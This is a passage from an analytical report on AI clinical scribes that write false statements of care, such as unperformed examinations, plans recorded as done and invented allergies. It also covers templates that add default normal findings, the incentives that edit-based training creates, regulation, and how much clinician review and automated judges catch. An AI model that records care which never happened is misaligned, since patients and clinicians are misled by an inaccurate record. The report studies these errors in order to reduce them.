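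Krishna and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen note about another patient overlapped slightly more with the reference note than the relevant remarks from the patient's own visit did (35.0 against 33.1 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap). A developer who chooses models by word overlap alone therefore has little protection against models that insert stock findings.

All of these models are now old. Many current scribes probably run on general-purpose models that follow written instructions, and those models may never have been trained on visits paired with their notes. Their training data presumably included many sample notes with full normal examinations, but it is hard to test from outside whether this affects a commercial scribe. *When Reasoning Hurts* uses a prompt that forbids adding normal findings, which suggests that its researchers expected models in 2026 to add them.

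### What the microphone misses

Suppose a clinician says "let me have a listen to your chest", is silent for twenty seconds and then says "okay, you can sit back". The recording is good evidence that an examination took place, but it does not contain the result. The model will usually be right if it writes "chest clear", and writing nothing would omit a real examination from the note. A developer who wants complete notes therefore has a reason to tolerate some guessing.

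*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026) describes how 17 family physicians in the Toronto area deal with this gap. The researchers interviewed them in late 2024, after watching five of them see patients and having the other twelve walk through their usual routine. Fourteen described scribes leaving out information that nobody had said aloud. One physician now asks patients who point to a sore spot to name it. Another found it awkward to recite pertinent negatives, the absent signs that help rule out a diagnosis, because "It's not relevant to the patient, but it's relevant to the note."

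Physicians sometimes have good reason not to say a finding aloud during a recorded visit. One told a patient that she had a lump that needed further investigation. Afterwards the physician wrote that the mass was large, immobile and fixed to the chest, which they would never have said to her. If a developer paired the finished note with the recording for training, the model would learn to add such details when the speakers had only mentioned a lump.

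The physicians mainly reported omissions, so the interviews do not show that silence on a topic leads scribes to invent content, but they do suggest why an invention can be worse than a blank. One physician used to glance at a short note while typing and wonder, "What bucket of questions did I forget to ask?" Most of the scribes in the study produced the note after the visit, when it was too late to ask. If the draft also contains negative answers to questions the physician never asked, the physician may never notice the gap.

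Video can capture some of the information that audio misses. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) used smart glasses to record ten pharmacists acting out interviews about a patient's medicines. A scribe built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in a structured record from 100 test recordings, first with sound and video and then with sound alone. The researchers checked 2,160 entries under each condition.

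| Result | Sound and video | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Commission errors | 36 | 52 |

Adding video removed nearly all the omissions but only about a third of the commission errors, and the drop in commission errors could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Commission errors rose from 13% of all errors with sound alone to 78% (36 of 46) with video, even though their number fell, because so few omissions remained.

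Most of the 36 were wrong details, such as a 145 mg tablet recorded as 160 mg. In one that was closer to invented care, the scribe gave pain as the reason for a medicine, although the recording contained no reason. The experiment is strong evidence that missing visual information causes omissions, but much weaker evidence that it causes inventions.

It also included no physical examinations. A camera could show whether a clinician put a stethoscope on the patient's chest, and so whether the examination took place, but not what the clinician heard.

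### Plausible content in place of a blank

Krishna and colleagues built a system in which one model picked out the remarks relevant to each section of the note. The system grouped remarks that were close together, and a second model turned each group into a sentence. When remarks were assigned to the wrong section, the second model sometimes invented content to fit the heading. One patient had said "I fractured my leg" and described a feeling that never quite went away, but under the heading for immunisations the model wrote "patient had a flu shot in the past." In other cases, it wrote under social history that the patient did not smoke.

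The system's design helps to explain this error. The second model had to write a sentence for every group of remarks, so it could not leave a section empty. It had also trained only on groups that annotators had matched to the right section, so its training included no case where the correct output was blank. Given an irrelevant remark, it wrote something common for that section. Krishna and colleagues describe the error but do not count how often it occurred.

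Writing each sentence from a small set of remarks still improved the notes overall. Evaluators kept 69% of the staged system's sentences, compared with 62% from a similar model that wrote the whole note at once, and discarded those that were wrong, repetitive or incoherent. *Leveraging Pretrained Models for Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2021) also reports fewer hallucinations with a multi-stage method. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that works directly from audio and queries the conversation separately for each section of the note. Its developers claim only that this "likely" ties the note more closely to the conversation. The flu shot example shows the risk in such designs, since each section's query needs to allow "nothing found" as an answer.

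Chen and Hirschberg told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to leave out anything the speakers had not explicitly mentioned and to write "N/A" in any section without information. Both models introduced far fewer outside terms than the model trained on ACI-BENCH. The instruction may have helped, but the models also differed in size and training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still invented content in the assessment and plan, where they tended to add their own suggestions, which do not falsely state that care occurred.

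A study's design can discourage a model from reporting that information is missing. Chen and Hirschberg's prompt for the older trained model listed topics to include, such as family history and known allergies. They removed the list from the GPT prompts because the GPT models would otherwise state that some of this information was not part of the conversation. Such statements make it harder to compare a draft with a reference note, but a clinician might find it useful to read that nobody had asked about allergies.

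The sound-only results from Menz and colleagues show that a recent model can leave a gap unfilled, at least when it fills in separate fields and can mark one as missing. The scribe got the strength and form of a medicine right in only 105 of 372 entries, presumably because the speakers often relied on the label for these details instead of saying them aloud. It made 52 commission errors across all fields, so at least 215 of the 267 wrong entries must have been omissions, which the researchers define as the scribe marking information as missing. Leaving a gap is harder in a free-text note, because a paragraph headed "Physical examination" looks unfinished without findings.

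The commercial products that Fox and colleagues audited filled some gaps with specific details that were not in the recording. When one patient said that a pain "started yesterday", the note read "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Another patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. The second error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack.

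These examples concern facts about the patient, but an invented examination could arise in the same way. In the telephone consultation about a rash, the note had an examination section to fill, and the patient's description was the closest material available. This explanation is inferred from the output. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products marked something as unknown, so the examples do not show how common gap filling is.

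### Plans, offers and retractions recorded as completed acts

In the consultation about the thumb splint, the clinician said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". A thumb spica is a splint that keeps the thumb still. Scribe A's note recorded the abandoned treatment as "Thumb spica applied". Faulty speech recognition cannot be the reason, because Scribe A worked from a finished transcript and its model received the word "not".

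To avoid this error, a model has to track who mentioned each piece of care, which patient and visit it concerned, and what became of it. "Let's get an ECG" is a proposal. If the clinician adds that reception will book it, the note should record a plan. If the clinician then remembers that the patient had one last month, there is no longer a plan. If a nurse comes in and attaches the leads, the ECG has probably taken place, though nobody may say so. The word "ECG" appears in all these conversations, and a short summary can easily include it without recording what happened.

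The clipped style of clinical notes makes it harder for a model to avoid recording care that did not occur. To expand a bare "ECG" into a sentence, the model has to add a verb, such as "ordered" or "performed", and the wrong verb can record a test that was never done.

A model may also learn the wrong rule from what clinicians leave unsaid. A clinician who says "I'm going to give you your flu shot now" usually gives the injection and moves on without announcing that it is done, and the correct note reads "flu vaccine given". A model trained on many such visits might learn to record a stated intention as a completed act. The note would be true whenever the act followed in the room, but if the patient still had to book the vaccine, it would record a plan as done. This explanation of the error is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis.

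Krishna's system had a simpler weakness, because it summarised each part of the conversation separately. In one visit, the doctor asked about chest pain twice, first about the present and later about the moments before a past fall. The note recorded that the patient both denied and confirmed chest pain, without indicating that the answers referred to different times. A model that reads the whole transcript does not have this limitation. But the clinician withdrew the thumb splint almost immediately after proposing it, so having the relevant words close together is evidently not enough to prevent errors.

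Models can also misidentify whom a remark is about. A physician told Huang and colleagues that when a man mentioned during his own appointment that his wife's leg hurt, the scribe put her complaint in his note. In the false record of advice on aspirin, the scribe similarly misidentified the doctor and visit the clinician was asking about.

The evidence that scribes lose these distinctions comes from finished notes. Fox and colleagues planted some difficult details in their own scripts and showed that products fail on them. They did not vary one detail at a time to find the cause. An experiment could do this with three versions of one transcript that differ only in whether the clinician performs the ECG, postpones it or withdraws it. If a product records the ECG as done in all three, its note does not depend on whether the ECG was performed. Moving the withdrawal further from the proposal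 would show whether distance makes the error more likely. Researchers could run this experiment on commercial scribes without knowing anything about the underlying models.

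## Templates, default text and vendor tuning

Templates and settings can also make a scribe record an examination that nobody performed. The words "lungs clear" in a draft may be the language model's invention, or they may come from a vendor's or clinic's template or the clinician's own settings. Only the vendor can correct a model that invents findings, but an administrator can edit a shared template, and a clinician can change a personal setting in minutes.

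### Tracing a sentence to its source

A clinic can usually find the source of an invented examination finding by recording a scripted telephone consultation in which nobody examines the patient. Staff run the recording through the scribe with the usual template, then again with the template switched off. If a normal chest examination appears only when the template is on, the template produced it, and the settings should show who wrote the line. If it appears in both drafts, the cause is the model or a built-in instruction that users cannot see, and the vendor has to fix it. A silent recording would be a simpler test, but some products may not draft a note without speech.

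Repeating the test also helps distinguish stock wording from invention. Stock wording should reappear word for word in every draft, including drafts for unrelated visits, while an invention is more likely to vary. But models also tend to reuse common phrases, so repetition alone does not prove that a template is responsible.

Sometimes the content of a sentence is enough to show whether it came from a template or from the model. No template could have described the patient's rash in the telephone consultation, so the scribe must have composed that examination section from the conversation. The invented neurological examination that a doctor reported to Avant is harder to trace, because a template that fills in the rest of a normal examination would have produced much the same draft as a model that extrapolated.

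The sources can also combine, because many template rules are instructions that the model has to carry out. Nuance's *DAX Copilot for Epic customizable templates* (2025) tells users of Microsoft's scribe in the Epic record system that it is difficult to predict how the model will handle every instruction, and that they should put no more than two if-then statements in a set of brackets. If the model misapplies a sensible rule, the note can contain a false line that the template's author never intended.

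### Defaults in vendors' help pages

Several vendors explain how to make a scribe record normal findings that nobody has spoken. The table summarises instructions from Microsoft's *How to edit default customizable templates* (for its scribe Dragon Copilot), Abridge's *Physical Exam Settings*, Heidi's older page *Conduct physical exams & reviews of system*, DrChrono's *Customize your clinical note templates using EverHealth Scribe* and DeepCura's *eCW Scribe-it Templates*.

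| Vendor | Text the scribe adds | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | "Normal" or "Within normal limits" for a body system | The template has the instruction and the recording does not mention the system |
| Microsoft | A fixed sentence, such as one about risks and benefits | Every use of the template |
| Abridge, Limited style | Standard normal findings around the few that the clinician mentions | A general remark such as "lungs are normal" |
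| Abridge, Expanded style | A full standard examination, changed where the clinician reports something specific | Included by default |
| Heidi | "Normal" under a heading | The finding is normal or nobody mentions it |
| DrChrono | Normal findings for the examination and symptom review | Present unless the clinician documents an exception |
| DrChrono | Prepared text, for example about counselling | A spoken phrase |
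| DeepCura | A normal finding in each part of the examination | Present unless the doctor documents an abnormality |

Microsoft's *How to edit a customizable template* gives the same fill-with-normal instruction for the version of its scribe inside Epic.

When a symptom review is pre-filled with normal text, the note says the patient denied symptoms that nobody asked about. DrChrono recommends pre-filled text for the examination, symptom review and social history, and model-written text for the history of the illness, assessment and plan. If a clinic follows this advice and a note records a normal examination that was not done, the error most likely came from the template rather than the model.

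Under DeepCura's template, the scribe must leave out any vital sign that nobody recorded but mark every part of the examination as normal unless the doctor documents otherwise. A "normal" finding implies that someone examined the patient, even though it looks less serious than a blood pressure with no source.

Advice can enter the note in the same way. Microsoft's sample sentence "Risks and benefits have been discussed with the patient" appears whenever the clinician applies the template that contains it. According to Microsoft's *How to use default customizable templates*, a setting called Auto-style applies a clinician's templates to every note. A clinician who uses this template with Auto-style will document the discussion even at visits where they forgot to have it. DrChrono's counselling text needs a spoken trigger, so the clinician decides each time whether to insert it. But the trigger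 may be much shorter than the advice the note then records.

Vendors set some defaults for clinicians. Abridge assigns most specialists an examination template when they first select their specialty, unless they have already chosen a template. On 13 July 2026 it moved psychiatrists and other behavioural health clinicians who were on the default template, or had never set one, to a Mental Status Exam template. The style setting presumably determines whether unspoken normal findings then appear in the note. A mental status examination usually covers thoughts of suicide, so a default in that part of the note could record an answer about them when nobody had asked the patient.

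Abridge's instructions conflict on how much the scribe fills in. The Limited and Expanded styles both add standard text, but according to *Capture a Physical Exam*, the examination section leaves out any body system the clinician does not speak about. *Physical Exam Best Practices* adds that the scribe does not expand general statements, so "Heart exam is normal" is recorded verbatim. Both passages may describe only the Conservative style, which adds no boilerplate. *Custom Physical Exam Templates Best Practices* advises clinicians to make separate templates for men and women so that the scribe does not generate irrelevant sections, which suggests that systems the clinician did not mention can still appear. A clinic can settle the question for its own settings with the telephone test.

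In *Want to customize what appears in each clinical note section?*, Microsoft tells clinicians that the AI includes only spoken information, and directs those who want unspoken examination text to templates. Both statements can be correct if "the AI" excludes the template, but the clinician signs a note that contains text from the AI and the template.

Other settings control which headings appear. Nabla's *Choosing a note template* lists several fixed sets of headings, one with a separate section for the physical examination. Nabla users can also hide a section by default, which would suit a clinician who works mostly by telephone. Nabla's *Basic Custom Instructions* explains how to write instructions for individual sections.

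Microsoft, Abridge and Heidi explain how to add default text but do not mention any colour or label that would distinguish it from findings the clinician spoke, though the products may have one. According to Nuance, template output enters the record as text in the Epic version of Microsoft's scribe, so a mark in the draft might be lost in the transfer.

### One visit under two rules

Suppose a patient with a sore throat sees a clinician whose template has headings for general appearance, throat, lungs, heart and abdomen. The clinician looks at the throat and says it is red, then listens to the lungs, which are clear, but says nothing about them. The clinician does not examine the heart or abdomen. One version of the template fills in "Normal" under any heading nobody mentioned, and the other deletes the heading.

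| Heading | What the clinician did | Fill with normal | Leave blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| General appearance | Saw that the patient looked well | Normal | No entry |
| Throat | Looked and described redness | Redness | Redness |
| Lungs | Listened in silence, heard nothing abnormal | Normal | No entry |
| Heart | Nothing | Normal | No entry |
| Abdomen | Nothing | Normal | No entry |

The fill-with-normal rule produces four unsupported statements. The statements about general appearance and the lungs are true, but those about the heart and abdomen are false statements of care. The leave-blank rule produces no false statements, but the clinician has to add the general appearance and the lung examination by hand.

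If the visit was by telephone and nobody mentioned an examination, the rule that fills in normal findings could produce five false entries. Microsoft's "empty section" instruction makes Dragon Copilot include the clinician's standard text even when the recording does not mention the body system. This is useful when a clinician examines a patient without saying the findings aloud, but with Auto-style switched on, the clinician would have to remember to remove the text after every telephone visit.

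A scribe that leaves unmentioned headings blank can still overstate an examination that did take place. One of Microsoft's sample rules deletes the row for the head, face and eyes if nobody mentioned any findings, but expands an unremarkable result into "Normocephalic, atraumatic; PERRLA". PERRLA means that the pupils are equal and round, and react both to light and to focusing on a near object. A clinician who remarks that the eyes look fine may not have tested either reaction.

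A rule that fills gaps with normal findings can also turn an omission into a false finding. By default, Dragon Copilot completes a template from both the transcript and its drafted note, but users can tell it to ignore the transcript. If they do, and the draft left out a heart murmur the clinician had mentioned, the scribe would have no record of the murmur when it applied the rule and would presumably write that the heart was normal.

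### Experiments with prompts and templates

Headings can lead a model to invent content even when a template has no default text. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) had language models write daily notes from transcripts of simulated ward rounds. They revised the prompt three times using a single case. Two physicians divided that case into pieces of clinical information and checked whether each note included them correctly.

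The early notes left out a great deal, so the researchers told the models to be thorough and added a compulsory subsection for orders and medications. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, omissions fell from 31.6% of the items under the first prompt to 18.0% under the fourth. Commission errors rose from 0.55% to 1.2%, which is less than one extra error if the first case had roughly 100 items, like each case in the second part of the study. The prompts affected models differently, and in another model omissions rose from 24% to 40% after the first revision.

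The template divided the plan by organ system because earlier versions had missed problems such as delirium. Verma and colleagues noticed that models then sometimes wrote plans under the endocrine or blood and cancer headings when the team had not discussed those systems. One note included a statement that no transfusion was indicated, although nobody had mentioned transfusion. This implies that the team considered the question, so it comes close to a false statement of care. The study supports a link between headings and invented plans but provides little evidence about invented examinations, because none of the researchers' examples of commission errors come from the examination, laboratory or imaging parts of the notes.

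In the second part, the researchers used the final prompt on five cases, including the one they had developed it on. They compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Average per note | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Commission errors | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Length | 535 words | 1,094 words |

Only the difference in omissions was statistically significant. The newer model's longer notes had more room for invented content, and the longer of its five notes tended to contain more commission errors. The study had very few cases, and its raters knew which model had written each note, so the apparent trade-off between completeness and invention needs further research. Verma and colleagues also changed several parts of the prompt at once, so they could not measure the effect of the organ headings alone.

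The Fox audit offers some evidence that templates don't cause most errors. One of Scribe A's two templates had 0.447 findings per note (63 in total) and the other had 0.461 (65 in total). Both templates also dropped diagnoses that the clinician had told the patient, 30 times in one and 23 in the other. Fox and colleagues reasonably attribute this error to the product's general note format.

But no invented examinations, advice or vital signs were found with either template, and these are the errors default text would be most likely to cause. The comparison shows that changing the template can leave the total number of errors almost unchanged. To test whether a fill-with-normal rule adds false examinations, researchers would need to run the same consultations through two templates that differ only in that rule.

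### What edits and ratings could teach a model

Vendors also adjust their models according to how clinicians respond to drafts. Abridge puts a star rating and a comments field at the bottom of each note in its web editor. Abridge's *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation* describes the edits that clinicians make before finalising a note as "a rich signal for modeling purposes". The company also monitors star ratings and the amount of editing when deciding whether a new model is ready for general release.

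Preference training is a common way to use such feedback. Developers collect pairs of outputs, label the better one in each pair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write text like the better one. If they label the draft that needed less editing as better, a false record of a normal examination that nobody corrects counts in the draft's favour.

The effect could be large even when clinicians read carefully. Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients, listens to the chests of 80 without describing the exam aloud and hears nothing abnormal, and does not listen to the other 20. A scribe that always writes "chest clear" needs 20 deletions if the clinician catches every false line, while one that never writes it needs 80 additions, so the first scores better on editing effort. If the clinician catches only 5 of the 20 false lines, the first scribe scores better still, with 5 edits, but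 15 signed notes record an examination that did not happen.

This argument is an inference about incentives. Abridge's use of edits as a signal does not establish that it rewards unedited text. The company can also find errors through annotations on de-identified past encounters and reports of specific mistakes from the organisations that use its scribe. Annotators who compare drafts with transcripts could flag an unsupported examination that the clinician missed in the draft, though they would still have to decide how to treat examinations that were performed but not mentioned aloud. A direct test would be to train one version of a model on edits alone and another on edits plus a check against the recording, then count the unsupported examinations in each version's notes.

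Star ratings alone are unlikely to correct the problem. A clinician who has not noticed a false line has no reason to lower the rating, while one who has to fill in several blanks might lower it. Comments are more useful because they can identify the false sentence, but few physicians in the San Francisco data sent them.

Tuning can also apply to a single clinician. EverHealth Scribe learns a clinician's writing style over time in the sections that the model writes. DrChrono recommends having the model write the history, assessment and plan. If the software learns from signed notes, a clinician who habitually writes "discussed risks and benefits" might start to receive drafts that include the phrase even when no template contains it and no such discussion took place. Whether this happens depends on what the software treats as style. The telephone test could reveal it if the clinic compared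 a new account with one that had been in use for months.

### The case for defaults and the safeguards

With default text, clinicians don't have to say every normal finding aloud. Empathia's *How to Capture Physical Exams (PE)* recommends macros, blocks of stored text that a command inserts, because they save time "while ensuring a complete record". Physicians used stored text long before AI scribes. Abridge compares its Expanded style to a macro. If a clinician performs the same examination at every visit and reports the exceptions, stored text can produce an accurate note with little effort.

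That defence depends on the clinician having performed the examination. Stored text can fill every heading without making the examination more complete. With a macro, the clinician also has to make a small decision at each visit to call it up. An automatic default removes that decision, and the clinician has to notice the text to reject it.

Commure's *Format of Physical Examination* supplies a ready-made normal examination of nine body systems, with an instruction to delete any system the clinician did not examine. This sensible instruction depends on the step that busy clinicians are most likely to skip. Blank headings are safer, and clinicians can already choose them through Microsoft's delete-the-row rules or Abridge's Conservative style. But true findings that the clinician did not say aloud will then be missing unless the clinician adds them. Clinicians who tire of adding them may paste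 in a full normal examination, which would again risk recording examinations that did not take place.

A scribe could keep much of the speed of default text by showing it in grey until the clinician accepts it, and deleting any grey text that remains at sign-off. A clinician who overlooked a line would then leave a blank instead of a false finding. The deletion would have to happen before the text reached the patient's record, because other clinicians could not recognise unaccepted text once it looked like the rest of the note. Verma and colleagues propose a similar flag for cases where a model silently corrects a transcript error.

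Asking the clinician to confirm each item is stricter. In the sore throat example, the clinician would confirm general appearance and the lungs with two clicks and leave the heart and abdomen unconfirmed. A single button to confirm everything would bring back the original problem, and clinicians might also click through separate items out of habit. For telephone visits, the software could use the appointment type in the record system to remove the examination section. This would block both default text and examinations that the model invents, but clinicians would need a way to restore the section if, for example, a nurse with the patient examined them during the call.

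## What clinicians catch at sign-off

A clinician can delete a false line from a draft whether the language model or a template produced it. Regulators in Britain and Australia expect clinicians to check what goes into the record, but a signature shows only that someone approved the note, not which errors they found or whether they read the draft.

### The weight placed on the signature

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain. Under the MHRA's *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products* (2026), a scribe intended only to summarise consultations is not a medical device. The guidance gives the example of a product whose summary the clinician reviews, and corrects if necessary, before saving it to the patient's record.

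This classification depends on what the manufacturer designs and markets the product to do, so a scribe does not become a medical device just because clinicians sign its notes without reading them. If it records an examination that never happened, that does not necessarily change its status either, because the MHRA does not treat unintended output in itself as a new purpose.

The MHRA calls hallucination a well-known behaviour of generative AI. It tells manufacturers to reduce such risks first through design, then through other protective measures, and last through warnings. By that ranking, a message asking the clinician to check the draft is the weakest safeguard. Software that deletes unconfirmed default text at sign-off would be a design measure. The MHRA's guidance does not cover how clinics should use scribes that are not medical devices, and it refers them to NHS England for that.

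NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to make sure users review and approve a scribe's output before anyone acts on it. The risks it lists for organisations to reduce include over-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever software produces. It also calls for organisations to continually audit clinical documentation, using monitoring data they analyse independently of the manufacturer.

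NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. Users must check the notes every time, soon enough for "a meaningful review". Once a professional has signed the summary as accurate, the organisation may delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy but removes the best evidence of whether the review caught errors. The guidance also suggests ending letters with a line that, like the University of Calgary's stock sentence, states that a professional has reviewed the content.

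In Australia, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) also makes health professionals responsible for verifying what enters the record. It does not count a scribe as a medical device if the scribe only summarises consultations and adds no clinical content that the professional did not explicitly state. Read literally, this description would not cover a scribe that fills in unspoken normal findings. But the TGA's examples of regulated products all involve suggested diagnoses, treatments or tests, so it is unclear whether a default "lungs clear" would count as added clinical content. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes a TGA report in which users said scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments that the clinician had not stated.

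According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, some doctors and patient advocates object that the British ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess. The Royal College of Physicians points out that suppliers previously had to register their scribes as Class I medical devices to join the NHS supplier registry. That requirement may have had some value, but it did not guarantee an independent test of accuracy, because outside certification is compulsory only from Class IIa upwards.

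In the United States, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) likewise says the clinician reviews the summary for accuracy, and warns that few independent studies have evaluated these tools. It also describes newer software that could assign billing codes without a human coder. A coder works from the note and could not tell that a recorded examination never happened, so replacing the coder removes little protection against this error. The clinician is usually the only person who attended the visit and also reads the note before the claim is submitted.

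### What edit logs record

Edit logs may be a measure of how much clinicians review notes before signing them. At UC Davis, the vendor supplied the share of words changed for 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes. Taylor and colleagues report that physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note, with the middle half of notes ranging from 2.5% to 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

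The log does not show whether an unedited note was a good draft that the physician read carefully or a bad one that the physician did not read. If the 143 unedited drafts contained hallucinations at the 11.5% rate physicians reported in the pilot's survey, about 16 would have entered the record with a hallucination. If physicians left these drafts unedited because they had checked them and found nothing wrong, the number would be close to zero.

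Heavy editing does not show that a physician was looking for errors. Physicians edited 85% of the logged notes but reported errors in only 32% of the drafts they rated. If the two sets of notes were similar, physicians edited at least 53% of the notes without finding an error they thought worth reporting, presumably to add details, cut text or change the style.

The vendor's formula divides the number of words added, replaced or deleted by the number of words in the finished note, so every word counts equally. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical 400-word draft that contains an eight-word description of a chest examination nobody performed.

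| What the physician does | Words edited | Share changed | False examination in the signed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the false examination | 8 | 2.0% | No |
| Adds 40 words to the plan | 40 | 9.1% | Yes |
| Replaces 100 words of the history for style | 100 | 25.0% | Yes |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0% | Yes |

Of the three physicians who make any changes, the one who corrects the false statement has the lowest edit rate. Changing "ECG performed" to "ECG ordered" would count as a one-word edit, for an edit rate of 0.25%.

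Clinicians' notes are not reliable enough for a researcher to assume that every difference between the draft and the signed note is an error caught. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the companion to their census, compared reference notes for 98 public consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 for the British notes and 7.1 for the American ones. Over half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts, not claims of undelivered care. Even so, a researcher who used such notes as an answer key would misjudge many drafts.

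### An experiment with planted errors

To measure how many errors clinicians catch, researchers need to know which errors were in the draft before review. Older work on speech recognition suggests that review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a narrative review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of speech-recognition notes. Review may catch fewer errors in scribe drafts, because errors in dictated text often look wrong on the page. The speaker also chose the words and may remember them, whereas a clinician reading a scribe's draft is seeing the sentences for the first time.

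The most direct experiment would be to plant false statements of care in scribe notes and count how many clinicians remove. The nearest available case is a 2025 study of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, led by Biro, who also led one of the simulated scribe audits. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians edited them out before "sending" the replies.

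Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors planted in draft replies, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. If that range describes the results for the individual errors, each one got past 65% to 75% of the physicians. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. The physicians corrected some drafts, but most of the planted errors got through.

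If clinicians missed false statements of care in notes at the same rate, 1.3% to 1.5% of signed notes would still contain an invented examination, down from the 2% or so of census drafts in which the panel agreed there was one. For all six groups of claims about care, the share would fall from a rough ceiling of 9% of drafts to between 6% and 7% of signed notes. These figures only illustrate the scale, because they combine simulated consultations with a test of a different task, and the census panel probably undercounted.

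The physicians in the experiment answered fictitious messages, so they had no recent visit to remember and their mistakes could not harm anyone. A clinician who signs a real note attended the visit and has a professional duty to get it right, which should improve detection. But a reply is usually much shorter than a note, and a physician can check for some errors by rereading the patient's message. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts. If false statements of care are rarer than this in practice, clinicians may grow used to accurate drafts and read them less closely.

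Fox and colleagues used the same message study as a human comparison for their automated reviewers, and they called the comparison indicative only. More direct experiments may exist, and one could be built from methods that already work. Clinicians would see actors playing patients, with scripts that make clear which examinations and questions took place, then sign draft notes into which researchers had inserted a few false lines. Some clinicians would review the draft immediately and others after an afternoon of further appointments. Counting the false lines left in each group's signed notes would show how many clinicians miss and how much the delay matters.

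### Why a false normal examination is easy to miss

Suppose a clinician opens a draft in the evening and reads "Heart sounds normal, chest clear". The patient came about a cold, and nobody listened to their chest. The line looks like ordinary clinical writing, so it doesn't stand out the way a temperature of 13.7°C would. It also fits the rest of the note. A wrong dose may conflict with the prescription, but a clear chest is expected in a patient going home with a cold. Neither the edit logs nor the message experiment tests these two arguments.

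The wording is also familiar from notes that physicians write themselves, as Berdahl's observers found. That familiarity may lead clinicians to overlook the same line in a scribe's draft, but this is only an inference because the observers did not study drafts.

To find the error, the clinician then has to remember the visit. UC Davis measured a typical delay of about four hours, but that was the time to the rating, not to the signature. It is less clear how quickly clinicians forget which parts of a patient they examined. The Australian doctor could no longer tell whether something in a draft had happened, but that is a single case.

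Checking a note against memory is difficult. *For the record* suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A false record of an examination is visible in the note, but the clinician can catch it only by noticing that the examination never happened. Routine examinations are easy to forget, so after a day of similar appointments, not remembering listening to a patient's chest is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

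Deciding whether to delete the line takes longer than the few seconds needed to delete it. In simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would total an hour and a half for 20 patients. The GAO cites a study in which scribes saved clinicians two minutes of documentation per appointment, so two extra minutes of checking would cancel that saving. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) raises a similar problem with drafted replies, in connection with a study of 146,000 patient-portal conversations. Researchers have measured these times, but it is still an inference that time pressure makes clinicians leave false examinations in place.

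### Automated second readers

A second language model, which developers call a judge, can compare the draft with the transcript before the clinician opens it. For their companion study, Fox and colleagues built a test set of 500 pairs of notes. In each pair, one note had been repaired to match its transcript, and the other was identical except for a single deliberate error. The main analysis used 495 pairs. The error was an addition or alteration in 202 of them and a removed fact in the other 293.

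The study tested eight simple judges, all using the same OpenAI model. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. The judges also differed in whether they answered yes or no or gave a score, and in whether they were run once or eight times. The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean version of the same note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

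The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing content. A judge can check a sentence in the note against the transcript, but a missing fact leaves no sentence to check. Two of the designs showed the same gap when the researchers switched to a model from Google's Gemini family.

This is fairly encouraging for detecting false statements of care, which are additions or alterations. But not all of the 202 errors were false statements of care, and a wrong dose is easier to verify than an invented examination. The researchers also tested a judge from their own commercial service, which scored 0.89 on additions and alterations and 0.52 on omissions, no better than its rivals.

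The paired scores also overstate what a clinic could expect, because a clinic has no error-free version of the draft to compare it with. Fox and colleagues tested judges on single texts using MEDEC, a collection in which physicians had labelled each text as correct or as containing one error. They set the best of the eight judges to flag 10% of the correct texts, and it found 51.3% of the errors. The judge had no transcript, so it could find only statements that looked clinically wrong. A falsely recorded normal examination seldom looks wrong, so a judge would need the transcript to find it.

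Even a judge with a 10% false-alarm rate would produce mostly false alarms if the error were rare. Suppose 9% of 1,000 drafts contained a false statement of care. At the MEDEC rates, the judge would flag 46 of those 90 drafts, along with 91 of the 910 accurate ones. If only 2% contained one, it would flag about 10 of those 20 drafts and 98 accurate ones, so roughly one flag in ten would point to a real error. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors. Thresholds also need local testing. When Fox and colleagues ran judges on 261 notes from the commercial scribes, none of the thresholds set on the test notes carried over.

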